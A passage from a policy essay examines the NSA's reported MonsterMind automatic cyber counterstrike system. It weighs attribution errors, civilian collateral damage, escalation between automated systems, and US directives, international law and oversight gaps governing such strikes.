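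These cases show that early evidence can be badly misleading, and an automatic counterstrike would have to rely on that evidence alone. They can't show how often attribution goes wrong, because investigators eventually worked out what had happened in all three, and a false flag that was never exposed would not be on the list.

### Damage beyond the target

A counterstrike on the correct machine can also harm people who had no part in the attack. Zetter argued that the United States would need to know which services depended on a system before striking it, or it might knock out critical civilian infrastructure. She cited Microsoft's attempt to shut down two botnets. Although the company had time to plan the operation, it disabled thousands of unrelated internet domains.

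Snowden said the NSA accidentally disabled a router in Syria, temporarily crippling internet access in a country at war. This would be a more serious example, but again his account is the only evidence for it.

Cyberattacks have already harmed hospitals. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world. US prosecutors say it came from the same Russian unit as Olympic Destroyer. The malware hit Heritage Valley, a health system in western Pennsylvania with two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites. According to the US Department of Justice, Heritage Valley lost its most important computer systems, including those for surgery and cardiology, for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month.

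NotPetya was an attack, not a counterstrike, and it did so much damage because it spread by itself, which a counterstrike against one address would not normally do. The comparison is more useful for judging the stakes in Snowden's example. Disabling a hospital's computers can endanger patients for weeks, even if the original attack on the bank lasted only a few minutes.

### The case for speed

The best argument for automation is Lynn's point that people are too slow. NotPetya could bring down an entire network in seconds, according to Demers. In the Christmas phishing campaign in the NSA's slides, getting approval and blocking the malicious domains took less than three hours the first time and less than 20 minutes a week later, which is still far too slow against something like NotPetya.

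However, this is mostly an argument for automatic blocking. Once the defender has blocked the attack, disabling the machine that sent it is usually much less urgent. Doing so can prevent future attacks, as Zetter described, but it can normally wait until a person has checked the target.

The argument for a fast counterstrike is stronger when blocking isn't enough. A large flood of traffic can fill the victim's connection before it reaches the victim's own filter, so the defender has to stop it further away. QFIRE's designers also needed speed because an injected response works only if it reaches the target before the genuine reply, which the NSA's slides summarized as "Less Latency = More Success!" Both reasons support interrupting an attack while it is under way, preferably with something brief and reversible, such as breaking a connection, but they are much weaker reasons for wiping a server.

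### Could two systems start a war?

Suppose two countries each have a system like the one Snowden described. A third party forges an attack on the first country so that it seems to come from the second. The first country's system retaliates against the second, whose system detects a real attack and answers it. The first system treats that answer as another attack. If each reply took 0.7 seconds, as in the NSA's 2010 measurements, the two systems could exchange more than 80 strikes in the first minute. That is an upper limit, since the NSA was timing an injected response, and disabling a computer could take much longer.

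The exchange grows if each strike does more damage than the one before it, and dies out if each does less. If each strike does r times as much damage as the last, the nth reply does rⁿ times as much as the original strike. With r at 1.1, the twentieth reply does almost seven times as much damage as the original strike. With r at 0.9, it does only about an eighth as much. Designers could also limit the number of strikes or make the system stop and call a person after the first one. But each country controls only its own system, and neither is likely to know the other's rules.

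A runaway exchange between computers would not become a war unless people decided to use other weapons. The danger is that they would have to decide after real damage had been done, with very little time to find out how the exchange began. If an American system had disabled Emirnet in February 1998, while Marines were heading for the Gulf, Iraq might have taken the loss of one of its few internet gateways as the start of an invasion.

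Jarno Limnell, director of cyber security at McAfee, thought the danger was serious even without this kind of loop. In a 2014 essay quoted in SC Media's *NSA works to automatically detect attacks, return strikes from foreign adversaries*, he warned that offensive actions "can easily lead to greater problems", and that having so many connected systems made side effects hard to predict. He argued by analogy with physical conflicts, not from a study of past cyberattacks.

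The cases above are a small sample, but they suggest that governments do not automatically escalate. NotPetya cost just three of its victims nearly $1 billion, and Demers said it was commonly called the most destructive cyberattack in history. The Justice Department responded with criminal charges more than three years later. In 1998, American officials suspected Iraq of the intrusions for a time but did not strike it over them.

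This is fairly good evidence against the idea that any serious cyberattack is likely to start a war. It is much weaker evidence about MonsterMind, because in each case people had weeks or years to decide what to do. Hamre's team needed about a week just to conclude that the intruders were probably not Iraqi agents, and a system like the one Snowden described would have retaliated long before then.

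## Who decides, and who answers for mistakes

Nobody would approve an individual MonsterMind counterstrike, but people would have to write the rules that trigger one. They would decide which patterns count as an attack, how sure the software must be about the source, and what it may do to the machine it identifies. They might make these decisions months before an attack, and the decisions would apply to every case that fits the rules.

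Lynn accepted this for the NSA's existing defenses. Because they act so fast, he wrote, their rules of engagement (orders on when and how forces may act) must be set "largely in advance". He called defining such rules for cyberattacks "exceedingly difficult". The rules have to distinguish between mere hacking, crime, spying and an attack on the United States, and then determine which response is necessary, proportional and justified under the laws of war and peace.

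A rule for striking back has to account for who is behind an attack, which a rule for blocking can mostly ignore. Disabling a foreign military server might be a lawful response to an act of war, while an attack from a teenager's laptop is a matter for the police.

An official who approves a rule for automatic counterstrikes accepts its mistakes in advance, without knowing which machines they will hit. If, to use invented numbers, the rule triggers 200 counterstrikes a year and 5 percent of them hit the wrong machine, the official has accepted about ten wrong strikes a year. An officer who approved each strike separately might make as many mistakes, but would at least have a chance to notice that an address belonged to a hospital.

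### The operator's switch

In public, the NSA described automated defense as something an operator controls. Herring and Willett, who worked in the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, wrote in *Active Cyber Defense* that actions should be "automatable and not inherently automatic". The paper is undated, but the latest access date in its references is February 2014, so it probably appeared within months of Snowden's interviews with Bamford.

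They compared the idea to a plane's autopilot. An operator who trusts certain actions can turn on automation and let the software run from beginning to end. When automation is off, the software queues its recommendations for a person to review, approve and carry out.

The switch alone is a weak safeguard, since nobody reviews individual actions while it is on. The limited scope is a stronger one. Herring and Willett focused on the Defense Department's internal networks and left the final decision about each machine to its owner. Their working example, SHARKSEER, combines commercial products to catch previously unknown attacks and responds only by blocking packets or letting them pass. An owner harmed by a bad rule can turn it off, but the hospital in Snowden's example would have no way to do so.

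The paper isn't evidence against MonsterMind, because it treats computer network attack as a separate activity, and a public paper would not have described a secret program anyway. It does warn that a clever adversary could turn poorly designed automation against itself. That warning is close to Snowden's worry, even though it concerns systems that act only on the defender's own networks.

Even without the switch, approval can become close to routine. During the Christmas phishing campaign described in the NSA's TUTELAGE slides, the time to approve and block new domains fell from under three hours to under 20 minutes, presumably because officials had already settled the same question. The next step would be to approve in advance the blocking of any domain tied to the campaign's malware, so the software could act in milliseconds. Both approvals were for blocking, and the slides don't show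 anyone approving a counterstrike.

### Who could authorize a counterstrike in 2013

When Snowden worked at the NSA, the main rules were in Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Barack Obama signed in October 2012. The 18-page directive, titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, was top secret until it leaked in June 2013.

The directive distinguishes blocking an attack from striking back. "Network defense" means protecting a system with its owner's consent and without unauthorized access to other systems. A "defensive cyber effects operation" is meant to disrupt, damage or manipulate systems outside US government networks to stop an imminent or ongoing threat. MonsterMind's counterstrike would almost certainly have counted as the second, even if the NSA had called it active defense.

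Any operation "reasonably likely" to have "significant consequences" needed the President's specific approval. Such consequences included loss of life, significant property damage, significant retaliation against the United States and serious harm to its foreign policy. The head of the agency conducting the operation judged how likely these consequences were.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Defense or another agency head with the right authority could act without waiting for the President. The action had to be necessary to prevent imminent loss of life or significant damage with "enduring national impact", for example to critical infrastructure. A ten-minute flood of traffic against one bank would probably not have met that threshold. The action also had to be limited, nonlethal in intent and unlikely to have significant consequences, and the agency head had to report it to the President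 as soon as feasible afterward.

A provision on "persistent malicious cyber activity" was a more plausible basis for automation. It required agencies to draft criteria and procedures for responding, which the President would approve in advance. Responses had to use the minimum action required and not be reasonably likely to cause significant consequences. The directive doesn't mention automation, so it neither allowed nor prohibited software that applied the approved criteria by itself.

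Software would have had trouble meeting some of the other requirements. The White House told agencies to make "all reasonable efforts, under circumstances prevailing at the time", to identify the adversary, the owners and location of the targets, and the people who might be affected. A government lawyer could argue that little effort is reasonable when the system has only milliseconds. That argument would be weak if the counterattack could have waited, because the government would have created the time pressure by automating the response.

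It is also unclear whether the test for significant consequences applied to each strike or to the whole program. If each strike has probability q of causing serious harm, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n strikes does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1 percent and n at 200, this is about 87 percent. An agency head who assessed each strike separately might never have to ask the President, but would have to if they assessed a year of strikes together. The directive's definition of defensive operations includes "related programs or activities", which favors assessing the program as a whole.

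### Delegation since 2018

Donald Trump replaced the directive in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text is still secret. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's general counsel said the memorandum allows the President to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Delegating authority to a secretary is very different from delegating it to software, but the change may have made an automatic counterstrike easier to authorize, because a secretary with standing authority might be able to approve rules of engagement that previously needed the President's signature.

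The case for delegation is fairly strong. Obama's directive called for coordination with the State Department, the Justice Department, the CIA and several other agencies, and an intruder may be gone before they all answer. When reports emerged in 2022 that Joe Biden was changing the approval process, Representative Mike Gallagher urged him not to. In a statement carried by WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022), he said that the memorandum gave the Pentagon "speed and agility" and that the operations it allowed were an essential deterrent. This supports letting a commander decide in hours instead of weeks, but it doesn't show that a commander is too slow.

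It is unclear what became of Biden's changes. In August 2026, the law-firm alert *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* still used NSPM-13 as its point of comparison for how the government approves offensive cyber operations.

### The exemption from the autonomous weapons rules

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 deals with weapons that choose their own targets. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Snowden's description of MonsterMind fits this definition well. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the directive covers nonlethal and "non-kinetic" force as well as bombs and bullets.

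The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't apply to MonsterMind. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The version in force when Snowden described the program, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), had a similar exclusion.

Without the exclusion, MonsterMind's designers would have had to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and test the system against adversaries who adapt to it. If the system could not finish an engagement within the limits its commanders intended, it would have had to stop or ask an operator for input. Under the 2023 rules, it would also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before its first use.

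The Department of Defense waives that senior review for some supervised systems that protect bases and vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Automatically blocking a cyberattack is a bit like using one of these systems to shoot down an incoming missile. Striking back is more like firing at the place the missile seems to have come from, which is a much bigger decision.

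Because of the exclusion, the military's best-known public safeguards for autonomous weapons do not cover a system like MonsterMind, though cyber operations still need approval under other rules.

### The rules in 2026

The main current policy on military and intelligence uses of AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5. In it, he ordered an update of directive 3000.09 by September 3. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update or kept the directive's exclusion for cyberspace. While the update was pending, Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

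NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An automatic counterstrike could meet that definition without a person approving it first, if someone watched the results and could shut the system down after a mistake.

The memorandum also keeps commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but that passage is about the law and Americans' civil liberties and privacy, so it would do little for a foreign hospital. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to those protections. The public text has no specific rule for AI-driven cyber operations, but a classified annex was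 due within the same 90 days and may contain one.

Another memorandum from June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), lets the NSA's director issue emergency directives to protect national security systems. The director can tell an agency to take "any lawful action" in operating its own system, but this gives the NSA no new authority to attack other parties' systems. The memorandum also revoked the 1990 directive that Herring and Willett had cited as a basis for their work.

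The government has been more willing to expand offensive operations against criminals. According to Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), Trump created a program on August 12 that lets vetted contractors, under federal control, act against foreign criminal groups. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* explains that contractors need the government's express written approval before an operation that affects a target's systems. This requirement seems hard to reconcile with an automatic counterstrike, unless one approval can cover many future actions.

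The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad* says the program excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or work wholly at its direction. A contractor therefore has to know who is behind a group before acting against it. Copied or stolen tools can make that very hard to tell, as the Olympic Destroyer and Turla cases showed.

No public US policy appears to authorize or ban an automatic counterstrike by the military, but the pressure to automate defense is growing. In Defense Daily's *Automated Cyber Defenses Needed To Keep Pace With Threat*, the NSA's research director, Gil Herrera, said defenses need automation because "hardly a millisecond goes by" without a probe somewhere in the world. With so many probes, automatic blocking makes sense, but automatic retaliation would create far more chances to hit the wrong target.

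### When the reply harms a third country

Suppose an automatic counterstrike disabled a Russian hospital. Under the 2001 rules on state responsibility from the United Nations' International Law Commission, a state answers for the conduct of its own agencies, even when they exceed their instructions. Software that the NSA builds and runs is the NSA's tool, so the United States could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. If the strike violated an obligation to Russia, the United States would owe reparation.

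It is harder to say whether it violated one. A state may sometimes take a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act meant to make another state stop breaking the law, but only against the state actually responsible. According to the commission's commentary, a state that relies on its own assessment acts at its own risk, so an honest mistake about Russia would not make the strike a lawful countermeasure. Self-defense requires an armed attack, and flooding a bank's website is very unlikely to count as one.

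The United States might argue instead that briefly knocking one server offline doesn't violate Russian sovereignty. Governments disagree about this, and Britain has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. The argument would be much harder to make if patients had died.

Obama's directive required operations to respect international law, including "matters of sovereignty and neutrality", and generally required consent from any country they were expected to affect. It allowed exceptions for approved military actions, for self-defense followed by notification, and for cases that the President personally exempted. If an automated system misidentified the country, any request for consent would probably go to the wrong government.

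Russia would also have to show who had disabled the hospital, which is the same attribution problem the American system faces. An agency that refuses to discuss its programs would be unlikely to help. The legal responsibility might be fairly clear but never enforced.

Within the US government, an analyst would have written the signature, an engineer would have set the threshold, a lawyer would have reviewed the rule and an operator would have left the system on. The official who approved the rule seems the best person to hold responsible, having accepted the risk on behalf of everyone else. Holding that official responsible requires a record of who approved the rule and what they knew about its error rate.

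### Secrecy and oversight

Some of the NSA's cyber-defense programs are secret even from most people with security clearances. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) describes a 2004 NSA document about Sentry Eagle, an umbrella term for the agency's most sensitive programs to protect "America's cyberspace". Only a "limited number" of people could learn the details, and each needed approval from one of a handful of senior officials. Few people would therefore be able to object to a bad rule in such a program.

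Obama's directive required agencies to report annually to the President on how they had used cyber operations and how well these had worked. It didn't require reports to Congress, although other laws can require them. It also included a temporary public statement that all US activities in cyberspace were consistent with the principles of a 2011 strategy. EPIC (2013) requested the directive under the Freedom of Information Act soon after Obama signed it, but the NSA refused to release it. The White House published a summary, but the public could read the actual rules only because someone leaked them.

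Congress also had trouble getting the 2018 replacement memorandum. Representative Jim Langevin, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, said it took more than 17 months, according to MeriTalk. After reading it, he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". His reaction is modest evidence that the memorandum was more careful than its critics feared, and a good argument for showing it to Congress earlier. Since 2017, a separate law has required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours of sensitive military cyber operations, which is quick for oversight but long enough for an automatic system to strike many times.

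Courts are an even weaker check. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court oversees some of the interception such a system would need, including the searches behind the 2012 surveillance memos, but it doesn't approve counterstrikes. To sue, a victim would first have to find out that the United States was responsible, and the government could then try to withhold the evidence as a state secret. NSPM-11 wouldn't help, because it includes the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

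The government has a good case for keeping the technical details secret. An attacker who knew the threshold for being blocked could stay just below it. Worse, an attacker who knew what triggered a counterstrike could provoke one on purpose and choose its target.

The government has a much weaker case for hiding who may approve a counterstrike and by what standard. The White House published NSPM-11 and reserved sensitive matters for a classified annex, and the Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons. The government could likewise disclose whether a person must approve each counterstrike without revealing any attack signatures.
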